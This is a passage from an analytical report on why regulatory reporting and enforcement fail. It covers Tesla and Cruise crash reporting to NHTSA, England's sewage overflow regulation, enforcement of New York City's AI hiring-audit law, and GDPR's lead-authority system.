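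NHTSA signed the consent order on 26 September 2024. Its basic two-year term ended around late September 2026, though NHTSA had the option to extend it by up to a year. Prosecutors can revive the criminal charge until about November 2027 if Cruise breaks its agreement with them. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, so there is less to supervise than either agreement was designed for.

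### Tesla's late reports

With Tesla, the dispute is about when reports arrived and whether some crashes are missing. On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into "numerous" Tesla reports submitted several months or more after the crashes (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Tesla had been required to report most of those crashes within one or five days of learning of them. According to NHTSA's opening summary (2025), many of the reports arrived in a single batch, and Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

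In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, a letter dated 10 October 2025, NHTSA listed more than 100 reports and asked when Tesla had first learned of each crash. It requested a history of every system outage since August 2021 that might have affected reporting. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that, according to a newspaper article, had killed four people.

Tesla's answers to the inquiry were due on 21 November 2025, and NHTSA does not appear to have published any finding or penalty from it by October 2026. At a penalty of $27,874 a day, a single report 150 days late could cost about $4.2 million. The maximum penalty for a related series of violations is about $139 million.

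A separate investigation has since raised the possibility that Tesla did not report some crashes to NHTSA. The agency is investigating whether Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which a human driver must supervise, warns the driver when glare, fog or dust blinds its cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the 18 March notice that escalated the investigation, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla had said that limits in its data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying crashes that happened while the software was running. NHTSA believes that these limits "could have led to under-reporting". According to the Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026), the investigation could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars.

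At least one of the nine crashes also appears in the October list of possibly late reports. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the warning system the next day. NHTSA does not say when Tesla learned of the crash, so the seven-month gap does not prove a breach. It is also unclear whether the report prompted the update, since Tesla may have found the crash and the defect together. But if it did, the delay in reporting also delayed a safety improvement.

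Unlike Cruise, Tesla has not admitted to hiding anything, and a broken data system is a plausible explanation. The formula applies only to harms that a firm knows about, so a firm can avoid the choice by not finding out. NHTSA has tried to close this gap by defining "notice" to cover information from any source, including news stories and lawsuits, whether or not the firm has verified it. This makes it harder for a firm to plead ignorance, but a firm whose cars send back less data still has an advantage.

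### The order in 2026

NHTSA eased the Standing General Order on 16 June 2025, according to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a note by the law firm Sidley. Firms now have five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an air bag goes off, or a person outside a car is hit. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also covers crashes that require a tow truck, and less serious crashes go into a monthly report.

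The order's legal footing became less certain in 2026. US agencies need approval from the White House budget office to collect information of this kind, and people need not respond to a request without a valid approval number. The office approved NHTSA's collection for three years on 6 March 2023. By May 2026 NHTSA was asking for "reinstatement" (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026), which suggests that the approval had lapsed. It is unclear whether a firm could have relied on the gap to withhold reports. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

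Some members of the public asked NHTSA to have the reports independently verified. The agency declined, saying that verification would add to firms' costs and delay reports it wants while the evidence is fresh. It already compares reports with police records, news stories and drivers' complaints. The risk of delay is a good reason not to check reports before firms file them, but rechecking a random sample afterwards would raise q without delaying any reports.

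### When a higher count is good news

A regulator that gets firms to report more will see its figures get worse. Suppose that harmful events fall from 1,000 to 900 in a year while the share that firms report rises from 30% to 50%. The official record will show a 50% increase in harm, from 300 events to 450, even though the public is safer and better informed.

If legislators or journalists judge the regulator by that number, it has a reason to prefer the old reporting system. The regulator may also target the wrong firms. NHTSA notes that automated driving systems tend to have many sensors and advanced data recording, so their makers can report crashes in detail. A maker with poor data will appear safer than a maker with good data, even if their cars crash equally often.

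Rule changes also make crash counts harder to compare over time. Mengesha and colleagues found a steep rise in NHTSA's count of self-driving crashes between 2024 and 2025, but the amendment took effect partway through 2025, so the two years were not counted under the same rules. The new rules would tend to lower the count, because they dropped some minor crashes, such as many in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated car. NHTSA also acknowledges on its crash-data page that firms had labelled some driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems and vice versa, and that it has changed how its charts sort the crashes. A batch of late reports like Tesla's would add another spike to any chart arranged by filing date.

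The severity of reported events helps distinguish better reporting from more harm, because firms can overlook a dented bumper more easily than they can hide a death. If reported deaths stay level while reports of minor damage double, reporting has probably improved. If both double, the roads have probably become more dangerous or busier, and total mileage would help show which. NHTSA has declined to collect total mileage with the reports because it uses them as an early warning of defects and does not intend them for comparing companies. That use is reasonable, but it makes the totals unsuitable as a measure of safety.

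### Protecting people who report

Higher penalties do little to make firms report harms that nobody else is likely to discover. If q is close to zero, q(P + D) is also close to zero, even if the penalty is large. Many near misses are unlikely to be discovered by outsiders. When a pilot briefly descends below the assigned altitude and nothing happens, the crew may be the only people who know.

US aviation deals with this by protecting people who report from some penalties. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will generally waive the fine or licence suspension for a person who reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate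 violations, crimes, accidents, or people who have committed another violation in the previous five years.

These exceptions limit the main danger of leniency, which is that people will take less care if they can escape punishment for anything by reporting it. The FAA also loses little information by excluding accidents, because they are the events investigators are most likely to hear about anyway. The system's drawbacks are that the FAA cannot tell from voluntary reports how often something happens and cannot use an anonymous report to punish anyone.

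Companies are unlikely to respond as pilots do. Pilots share the danger they report, and a confidential report does them little harm. A carmaker that reports a defect may have to recall millions of cars, and no promise of confidentiality would remove that cost. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, makes the same distinction. It cites low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines, and concludes that reporting may work better when reporters share an interest in disclosing the risk, or when the law adds a safe harbour or some other incentive.

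They name other conditions for a useful system, which are relevant to the new AI incident-reporting laws. Firms must be equipped to detect the events they have to report. The agency needs staff to read the reports, ways to pass them to whoever can act on them, and existing legal powers it can use early on. The forms should be easy to fill in and the rules easy to change. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow, clearly defined set of harms and widening it as reports reveal new ones, because very broad criteria can make the important reports hard to find. But a system that starts narrow will at first leave out unfamiliar harms, which may be the ones a regulator most needs to hear about.

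They also recommend combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, which seems right. A regulator could compare the two and would be more likely to discover what a developer left out. It is harder to defend their suggestion that a developer could be exempt from mandatory reporting if it tests its product sufficiently before release and publishes a summary. Tests before release cannot reveal failures they don't cover, and an exempt developer would have no duty to report those failures when they happened.

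## How guidance and permits made unlawful sewage spills acceptable in England

English regulators had unusually good data on sewage spills. By 2020 the Environment Agency, which regulates pollution, was publishing yearly figures on how often and for how long sewer outlets discharged into rivers and the sea. Hundreds of outlets were spilling more than once a week on average. But official guidance and the companies' permits had replaced the legal test with an easier one, so spills that were probably unlawful did not count as breaches.

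A combined sewer carries both household sewage and rainwater to a treatment works. A heavy storm can fill it, and without an outlet the sewage would back up into streets and homes. The outlet, called a combined sewer overflow, releases the excess into a river, a lake or the sea, usually with no treatment beyond a basic screen. A storm also swells the river, which dilutes the sewage. A spill in light rain or dry weather can do more damage because there is less water to dilute it.

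Much of what is known about the regulators' part in this comes from the Office for Environmental Protection (OEP), a watchdog that has checked whether public authorities obey environmental law since it took up its powers in January 2022. Of its three reports on overflows, the *Investigation report addressed to the Secretary of State* (2025) covers the environment department, Defra, and its minister. The other two cover the Environment Agency and Ofwat, the economic regulator of water companies.

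### Who had to do what

Section 94 of the Water Industry Act 1991 requires each company to keep its area "effectually drained". Regulations made in 1994 to put an EU directive into British law also require companies to design, build and maintain sewers using the "best technical knowledge not entailing excessive costs", including to limit pollution from overflows. A breach of the regulations counts as a breach of section 94. The last deadline for compliance was 31 December 2005.

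Three authorities shared the work of making companies comply:

- The Environment Agency gives each overflow a permit, sets the conditions, carries out inspections and can prosecute a company that breaks them.
- Ofwat controls the prices that companies charge and enforces section 94.
- The Secretary of State, who heads Defra, issues guidance, can give the Agency directions and, in the OEP's view, must also enforce section 94.

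The Agency itself cannot enforce section 94. Under section 18 of the Act, an enforcement authority that is satisfied that a company is breaching section 94, or is likely to, "shall" make an order to secure compliance. That word makes this a mandatory duty, unlike NHTSA's power to inspect carmakers' records. Section 19 allows three exceptions:

- The breach is trivial.
- The company has given an undertaking, a formal promise to put things right, and is keeping it.
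- Another duty in the legislation prevents the authority from acting.

The third exception may be the widest, because Ofwat and the Secretary of State also have a general duty to make sure companies can finance their work.

The words "is satisfied" could also let an authority avoid enforcing the law, since an authority that never investigates will never be satisfied that anyone has broken it. But in November 2023 Ofwat accepted that when evidence suggests a breach, it must take reasonable steps to find out whether there is one.

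### Guidance that replaced the legal test

In July 1997 Defra's predecessor issued guidance on the 1994 regulations. The regulators and representatives of the water companies had helped draw up much of it. The guidance listed six criteria for deciding that an overflow was "unsatisfactory" and that its permit needed review. Four concerned the effects of the sewage: visible debris with a history of justified complaints, a decline in the river's official quality class, a failure to meet bathing-water standards, and a breach of other water-quality standards. The other two were discharging in dry weather and breaking the permit's conditions.

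Under the guidance, an overflow classed as satisfactory complied with the regulations. None of the criteria for this class concerned how often it spilled. An overflow could discharge untreated sewage every time it rained and remain satisfactory, as long as it kept to its permit and nobody could show what harm it did. The harm from one overflow is often difficult to show, because the same river may also receive farm run-off and sewage from other outlets.

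The criteria were older than the regulations they were supposed to implement. The Environment Agency's predecessor had used an earlier version in 1993, so officials seem to have fitted the new law into their existing system. Planning-style appeals then strengthened the guidance. In 2007 an inspector deciding appeals for the Secretary of State wrote that only "truly exceptional circumstances" would justify departing from it.

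In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the UK over overflows in London and at Whitburn, in north-east England. The judges set out a test with two stages:

1. Does the overflow discharge only in exceptional circumstances, such as unusually heavy rain? If so, the discharges are lawful.
2. If not, would preventing the discharges impose disproportionate costs? If it would, they are still lawful. Otherwise they are not.

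The court did not set a maximum number of spills, although the European Commission had indicated that more than 20 a year would be a cause for concern. Under the test, a regulator no longer had to prove harm to the river before questioning an overflow that spilled in ordinary rain, as it had under the 1997 approach. Harm became relevant only at the second stage, in weighing the cost of a remedy against its benefits.

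Defra did not change the 1997 criteria. In October 2012 the Environment Agency issued its own guidance, with very similar criteria, and kept it in force until 2018. Neither Ofwat nor the Secretary of State took enforcement action against the companies whose overflows had been before the court. Defra knew that overflows were a problem. In July 2013 Richard Benyon, one of its ministers, wrote to the companies' chief executives that discharges were "increasingly becoming a reputational issue", although the court's ruling had made them a legal issue too.

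From 2015 companies fitted event duration monitors, which record how often and for how long an overflow discharges. According to the government document *Pollution from water industry waste water*, the share of overflows monitored rose from 10% in 2015 to 100% in 2023. Spill totals from those years are therefore a poor guide to trends, but the data were good enough to identify individual overflows that spilled too often, and by 2018 they were beginning to show many of them.

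The Agency responded by setting numerical thresholds, first in 2017 guidance and then in its 2018 Storm Overflow Assessment Framework. A company had to investigate an overflow that averaged more than 40 spills a year over three years, or one that spilled more than 60 times if only one year of data was available. An overflow could therefore spill every nine or ten days without reaching either threshold. According to Water Magazine's *Environment Agency says spill count and duration remains unacceptably high across England* (2025), the average English overflow spilled 31.8 times in 2024. It would have passed a test meant to identify spills outside exceptional circumstances.

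An investigation could also end without any improvement. The framework's decision chart, published by the companies' trade body (Water UK, 2018), includes a box marked "Do Nothing" for cases where the costs are disproportionate to the environmental benefits. The court's second stage allows that result. But the companies carried out the cost-benefit assessments themselves, and the OEP found inconsistencies and gaps in them.

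### How each authority relied on another

The Environment Agency wrote permits using criteria from the department's guidance. Ofwat relied on the permits, and Defra relied on Ofwat. None of the three applied the court's test.

According to the OEP's *Decision Notice* (2024) to Ofwat, Ofwat wrongly believed that any spill allowed by a permit also complied with section 94. That would have been true only if the Agency had put adequate conditions in every permit and kept them up to date, which it had not done. Until the Agency began adding spill thresholds to permits, a company could spill very often without the number of spills alone breaching its permit.

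Ofwat's duty was to enforce the Act, so it needed its own view of whether companies were complying with it, as it now accepts. Relying on permits is quicker for a regulator, because it only has to compare a company's records with a list of conditions, while the two-stage test requires rainfall data, a model of the sewers and estimates of costs and benefits. It also avoids contradictory demands, since a company that has kept to every condition has some reason to complain if a different regulator then declares it in breach.

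Ofwat's other mistake was to treat only "systemic" failures as breaches of section 94. In a 2019 decision against Southern Water, it said that individual permit breaches were unlikely to breach section 94, and that it would look for breaches that were numerous, widespread or persistent. It had similarly told companies, in a 2006 letter about sewer flooding, that one property flooding once was less likely to amount to a breach than several flooding repeatedly.

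The OEP objects that Ofwat treated two questions as one. Whether a company has broken the law is a question of fact, and a single spill can be enough. The exceptions in section 19 then determine whether the regulator may leave the breach alone. By deciding that small failures were not breaches, Ofwat avoided saying which exception applied. This matters for the public record, because a regulator that relies on an exception has at least acknowledged the breach.

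Ofwat also thought it had broad discretion even after finding a systemic failure. It chose not to pursue some pollution incidents at Thames Water on "administrative priority grounds", partly because a criminal court had already fined the company £20 million for them. That was a sensible use of limited staff, but neither an earlier fine nor a heavy workload is among the exceptions in section 19.

As a result, neither regulator dealt with unlawful spills at individual overflows. Ofwat appears to have regarded them as the Agency's responsibility, although the Agency could enforce only the permits. The gap included even Whitburn, which the 2012 judgment had covered. In November 2023 Ofwat accepted that it had not made reasonable enquiries into whether it needed to act there.

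Defra could have enforced the companies' duties itself, but it maintains that Ofwat became the only enforcer when the Secretary of State authorised it to enforce them in November 1990. The OEP found no evidence that either Defra or Ofwat had tried to enforce the law on overflow discharges before the Southern Water case, and that case concerned treatment works.

### One overflow under two sets of thresholds

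The Agency lowered its thresholds in March 2025. An overflow now needs investigation if its average number of spills a year exceeds the figure in the right-hand column:

| Years of data | 2018 threshold | 2025 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 50 | 20 |
| 3 (or more, since 2025) | 40 | 10 |

Take an invented overflow that spilled 44, 31 and 36 times in three successive years, mostly in moderate rain. Its average is:

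(44 + 31 + 36) / 3 = 37

Thirty-seven spills a year is about one every ten days, which is hard to call exceptional. The second stage of the court's test would therefore require the company to look for an affordable remedy. Under the 2018 framework the company probably would not have looked for one, because 37 is below the threshold of 40. The overflow would also comply with its permit if the permit did not limit the number of spills. Ofwat would then see no breach, and the spills could continue for decades.

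The figure of 37 is far above the new threshold of 10. The Environment Agency's *Storm overflow assessment framework 2025* (2025) first lets the company leave out any year of exceptionally high rainfall, meaning a level expected only about 5% of the time. Suppose the first year qualifies. The remaining two average 33.5, still well above the two-year threshold of 20. The company then looks for blockages and broken pumps, finds none, and uses a computer model to confirm that the sewer is too small.

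Next the company assesses the damage to the river and compares remedies. Suppose a £4 million storage tank would reduce spills to nine a year and bring benefits worth £5 million. A larger £9 million tank would reduce spills to three a year but bring benefits worth only £6 million. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the company has to build the smaller tank. If it refuses, the spills breach section 94, and the enforcement authority must make an order unless an exception applies.

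If even the cheapest remedy cost £20 million and brought the same £5 million of benefits, the spills would probably remain lawful under the 1994 regulations. The company would still have to reduce them eventually, because a separate government plan limits every overflow to an average of ten rainfall events a year by 2050, regardless of cost and benefit.

The new thresholds therefore make companies ask the second question about many more overflows, but they do not define an unlawful spill. The Rivers Trust, a charity, counted 15,742 investigations in the 2025 data, 65% more than the year before. It attributes part of the increase to the lower thresholds.

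### The OEP's findings

The case began with a complaint on 13 September 2021 from a charity, the Salmon and Trout Conservation Trust, which is now called WildFish. The OEP opened its investigation on 28 June 2022 and notified the three authorities of its suspicions in September 2023. It issued decision notices on 12 December 2024, and Burges Salmon's *Strengthening storm overflow regulation*, a law firm's summary, dates the final reports to 11 December 2025. The OEP found eight failures to comply with environmental law:

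- Defra had misstated or misunderstood the law in its guidance and in its view of section 18. It had failed to make enforcement orders, and it had failed to secure the pollution controls that another set of regulations required.
- The Environment Agency had not taken proper account of the law in its guidance on permits. It had set permit conditions that were too weak, and it had failed to review permits properly.
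- Ofwat had misunderstood both the companies' duties and its own, and it had failed to make enforcement orders.

Ofwat conceded most of this. The OEP accepts that Ofwat had been acting on a correct understanding of the law since 27 June 2022, when it asked companies for monitoring data on every overflow in their networks. That was nine months after the complaint and the day before the OEP opened its investigation. The complaint may well have helped bring about the change, but Ofwat had already announced an investigation into all the companies' treatment works in November 2021.

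Defra's public reply, Defra (2024), referred to continued cooperation with the OEP. In its formal response of 12 February 2025, Defra denied that it had broken the law at all but agreed to make changes.

It described the 1997 guidance as a historic "working document" without statutory force, and said it had no duty to amend or withdraw it. But inspectors acting for the Secretary of State had told companies and the Agency to rely on the guidance, and the Agency had copied some of its criteria word for word. The OEP also cites a Supreme Court ruling that guidance is unlawful if it misstates the law and leads people to break it.

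Defra argued that it had no duty under section 18 to enforce once it had authorised Ofwat to do so. The OEP believes that both had the duty. It adds that, even if Defra is right, the Secretary of State could have withdrawn the authorisation and should have considered doing so when Ofwat failed to act. This is a good answer because Defra was responsible for some oversight on either reading, though its failure would be less serious if its own reading is correct.

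Defra and the OEP also disagree about how often cost can excuse frequent spills, and Defra's position has stronger legal support. The EU court held in 2012 that states may invoke disproportionate costs "by way of exception only", which the OEP takes to mean rarely. But the High Court rejected that reading in 2023, when WildFish challenged the government's plan to reduce spills. The OEP replies that the case was about whether the plan was lawful, not about past regulation. That is true, but the judge directly considered what the 2012 ruling meant.

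If cost excuses many frequent spills, the failure was smaller, because fewer overflows were unlawful and Ofwat had fewer orders to make. The OEP concluded only that "a significant number" of overflows were more likely than not in breach. A precise figure would require a sound cost assessment for each overflow that spills in ordinary weather, and for years the regulators did not require many of those assessments. The OEP also accepts that the law may justifiably have seemed unsettled before the 2012 judgment, so the case against the authorities is much stronger for the years after it.

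The OEP closed the investigation because the authorities had changed what they were doing, and it left the legal disagreements unresolved. A court could have settled them through judicial review, which tests whether a public authority's decision or failure to act was lawful. Defra never corrected one of its failures. Its duty to secure the pollution controls applied from January 2004 until 31 December 2020, when it ended because the law changed after Britain left the EU.

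### Corrections, penalties and the end of Ofwat

Defra withdrew the 1997 overflow criteria in March 2025. The replacement, *Storm overflows*, says that understanding of the legal requirements has "evolved" since 1994, which avoids admitting a mistake. In September 2025 Defra signed an agreement with Ofwat and the Agency on who does what and when to refer a problem upwards.

The OEP reported in July 2025 that the Environment Agency still had to review 8,400 permits for combined sewer overflows and would start adding spill limits or thresholds in 2026. The thresholds will let the Agency take enforcement action over the number of spills, according to its *What are the 2024 EDM annual returns* (2025). The permit will remain the practical test of whether a spill is legal, but it will be closer to what the law requires.

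Ofwat rewrote its enforcement guidance in April 2025 and finished five investigations between March and September. It made an enforcement order against Thames Water and accepted undertakings from Yorkshire Water, Northumbrian Water, Anglian Water and South West Water. In January 2026 Ofwat put the undertakings from Anglian, South West and Wessex Water at more than £95 million. Undertakings are commitments offered by the companies, which section 19 lets Ofwat accept in place of an order, so this sum should not be added to criminal fines. The Environment Agency counts 65 completed prosecutions of water companies since 2015, with fines of more than £151 million. So the Agency was punishing some pollution throughout the years when nobody was enforcing section 94 against overflows.

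It is too early to tell whether the corrections have reduced spills. Spills fell by 35% in 2025, to 291,492, according to Design and Build UK's *Fewer and shorter storm overflow spills in 2025, new monitoring data shows* (2026), a reprint of the Agency's announcement. The Agency attributed much of the fall to unusually dry weather after a very wet 2024. The Rivers Trust notes that the Thames Water region was nearly 35% drier in 2025 than in 2024, and discharges there fell by 60%.

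On 8 January 2026 the OEP announced that, in a separate case, it had found possible failures by Defra and the Environment Agency to comply with the regulations that protect the quality of rivers, lakes and coastal waters. The law requires plans for individual bodies of water, but the OEP found that the plans tended to be generic, and that the authorities had adopted them despite low confidence within government that they would work. It considers the 2027 targets highly likely to be missed. These are still suspicions, which the OEP set out in information notices. In the overflow case, it issued such notices 15 months before its decision notices.

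The government intends to merge the overlapping regulators. Its white paper of 20 January 2026 proposed abolishing Ofwat and giving one new body the water functions of Ofwat, the Environment Agency, the Drinking Water Inspectorate and Natural England (Mondaq's *Water Sector Reforms*). Ofwat was unlikely to close before 2027, according to The Independent's *Water companies to undergo ‘MOTs’*. The legislation was still only planned on 30 September (Business Quarter's *Water Bill widens state ownership options* (2026)). In November a committee of MPs called for the new framework to be in place by 2030 and for sufficient checks on the data that companies supply (Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Reforming the water sector* (2026)).

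A merger would put the officials who write permits and those who enforce section 94 in the same organisation, so they could no longer leave a breach to another regulator. The original error was in guidance from a government department, so a merger would not have prevented it. A merger could also make a similar error harder to discover, because no second regulator would have a reason to question a lax permit, and outside scrutiny would then matter more. Later in November the government announced that CCW, the water consumers' body, would become a "Water Watchdog" with stronger powers to demand action from the regulator, though its remit is to protect customers, not rivers.

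The wording of the new regulator's enforcement duty will matter as much as the regulator's structure. The white paper promises the regulator more flexibility, within limits. If Parliament replaces "shall" in section 18 with "may", the regulator will be able to set sensible priorities openly, as Ofwat tried to do with Thames Water. But a future watchdog that found another decade of inaction would find it much harder to show that the inaction was unlawful.

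## Too few staff, too few inspections and penalties too small to matter

A regulator can apply the right legal test and have a firm duty to enforce it, and firms may still break the law because they expect to get away with it. The economist Gary Becker formalised this reasoning in 1968. A firm that cares only about money complies when

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the regulator catches and penalises the firm, F is the penalty, and G is what the firm gains by breaking the law. The condition resembles the one for concealment, except that the firm is now deciding whether to break the law rather than whether to admit that it did.

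A firm pays only if an inspector checks it, the inspector recognises the breach and the agency then imposes a penalty, so p is the product of three chances. Take an invented employer that gains $80,000 a year by skipping a test the law requires. The penalty is $500,000. The agency checks 20% of employers a year, its inspectors recognise half the breaches they come across, and the agency penalises half of those. The employer's expected penalty is:

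0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $500,000 = $25,000

The employer skips the test. If the agency doubles its inspections, the expected penalty rises to $50,000 and the employer still skips it. If the inspectors also learn to recognise every breach, the expected penalty reaches $100,000 and the employer complies. The legislature could make the employer comply without extra inspections, but only by raising the penalty above $1.6 million.

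Many firms obey laws even when nobody enforces them, because they are cautious or care about their reputation. The condition is most useful for predicting what the firms with the most to gain from breaking the law will do.

### A hiring law that relied on complaints

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023. The law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people for hiring or promotion. Under the text in AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021), an employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software on them.

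The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.7 (21 / 30). Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but not to do anything else about a low one.

The New York City Administrative Code (2021) sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. At $1,500 a day, penalties for a full year of unlawful use would total about $547,500. The total could be much higher, because each failure to notify a candidate is also a separate violation, and an employer may screen thousands of candidates.

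G includes more than the auditor's fee. A published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant sue or draw the attention of the federal agency that handles employment discrimination, and either could cost an employer more than the city's penalty. A large employer with a bad result might therefore prefer not to publish it, even if it thought the city had a fair chance of finding out.

That chance was small because New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints from applicants. In *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), its answers to common questions, DCWP asks complainants to give the name and type of the tool. Applicants usually learn of a tool from the employer's notice, so employers who commit the plainest violation, using a tool without telling anyone, are the least likely to face a complaint.

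### Why a missing notice may be lawful

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to measure compliance a few months after enforcement began. They had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

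The data don't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Some employers use no such tool. Others send the notice by post or email, which the law allows, and the students would not have seen those notices because they did not apply for jobs. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs because of the law, though it used them elsewhere. Its missing notice is a sign that the law had some effect.

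The law's largest loophole is its definition of the tools it covers. Under DCWP's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law can therefore cover one employer but not another that uses the same software. Each employer decides for itself whether its use counts, and outsiders cannot see how it decided. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

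Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an investigator who finds nothing published cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law. Nobody knows how many employers have a duty to publish, so nobody can calculate the share that failed to do so. The sample also over-represented employers that recruit Cornell graduates, and retailers or warehouses may behave differently.

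Some employers appear to have withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but in a companion study, people who worked in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also recalled clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These recollections come from people who sell audits, so they are weak evidence of how common the practice is. But employers have an incentive to withhold bad results, and one employer in the study had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8.

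A longer search also found few audits. After hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, had found 116 by November 2024, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The city kept no central register, and some employers replaced their old audit each time they posted a new one.

A register would help most if every large employer had to file a yearly statement on whether it used a covered tool. A missing audit from an employer that had answered "yes" would then be a clear breach. An employer could still falsely answer "no", but investigators could check that statement.

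### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 (Report 2024-N-6). The auditors concluded that the agency's system was "ineffective".

The state auditors first tested the complaints process by calling 311, the city's public hotline. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, says that there were only 12 calls, that three reached the right place, and that the agency had received two complaints in two years. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer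 that had allegedly broken the law.

DCWP had also checked 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. Nobody has investigated the 17, but if even half are real, DCWP's staff had recognised about one violation in nine, and the agency would have gained little by checking more companies in the same way.

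DCWP's choice of companies was also a problem, because it took them from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. An employer that used a tool but published no audit could not have been on those lists, so neither DCWP's count nor the Comptroller's covers the most serious kind of violation.

DCWP blamed a lack of resources, with some justification. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told a city council committee that the agency she then led was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the city had given it no new resources for the law. But a shortage of money does not explain why DCWP hardly used the free technical help that another city office had agreed to provide, or why its staff did not use the agency's own enforcement workbook when they reviewed the 32 companies.

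It is less clear how far the agency could have gone without complaints. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the agency no proactive powers of investigation, while the Comptroller's auditors say that the agency may enforce proactively. The law's text partly supports both. The city's lawyers "may initiate" a court action without first receiving a complaint, but the law contains no express power to demand records from an employer that denies using a tool. The agency needed no special power to examine published audits more closely, which is all the Comptroller's staff did.

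DCWP replied to the audit that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak evidence that employers were complying, because the agency had barely looked for violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, train staff, check that employers renew their audits each year and consult the technical office more often. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors had found, though it might review some.

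Because of those refusals, p stays close to its earlier value for an employer that publishes nothing. Better routing will help applicants who already know that an employer used a tool on them, but hardly any applicants knew this.

The agency has since become much tougher in other areas. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, took over in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a lawsuit to shut down a delivery company, a settlement of over $5 million with delivery platforms, and a judgment against an employment agency that included $2.2 million in civil penalties. None of these cases concerns a hiring tool. In June, National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still discussed what would happen "if" DCWP carried out the audit's recommendations.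 DCWP does not appear to have announced any penalty under Local Law 144 since the audit. Its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* web page still has a note that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023.

The city council is considering a bill that would let people complain to DCWP about violations of city AI rules and receive 25% of any money the city recovered, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. The reward wouldn't help applicants find out that software had rejected them, so it would probably work better on employees of the companies concerned, who know which tools their employer uses.

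### One authority for the whole of Europe

Since May 2018, authorities enforcing the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) have been able to impose large fines for serious breaches, up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The weak point in enforcement is that a single national authority has to handle most of the work in a cross-border case.

That lead authority is the one in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. For Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the authorities of the other countries concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up mainly of the heads of the national authorities, settles the dispute with a binding decision. The system spares companies from answering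 to a separate regulator in every country. But the other authorities can object only once they receive a draft, and the GDPR sets no fixed deadline for the lead authority to produce one, requiring only that it do so "without delay". Until then, the other authorities can do little except impose emergency measures lasting up to three months.

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian campaign group noyb complained that Facebook was forcing users to let it process their data for personalised advertising. The DPC circulated its draft decision in October 2021, more than three years later. It accepted Facebook's argument that such advertising was part of its contract with users, and proposed a fine of no more than €36 million for failing to explain this clearly. Some of the other authorities objected. In December 2022 the Board rejected the contract argument and ordered a higher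 fine, and in January 2023 the DPC announced a fine of €210 million.

More staff might have shortened the first three years, but they would not have changed the DPC's view of the law, which kept the proposed fine low. The DPC's budget had grown roughly tenfold, from about €2 million in 2014 to €19 million in 2021.

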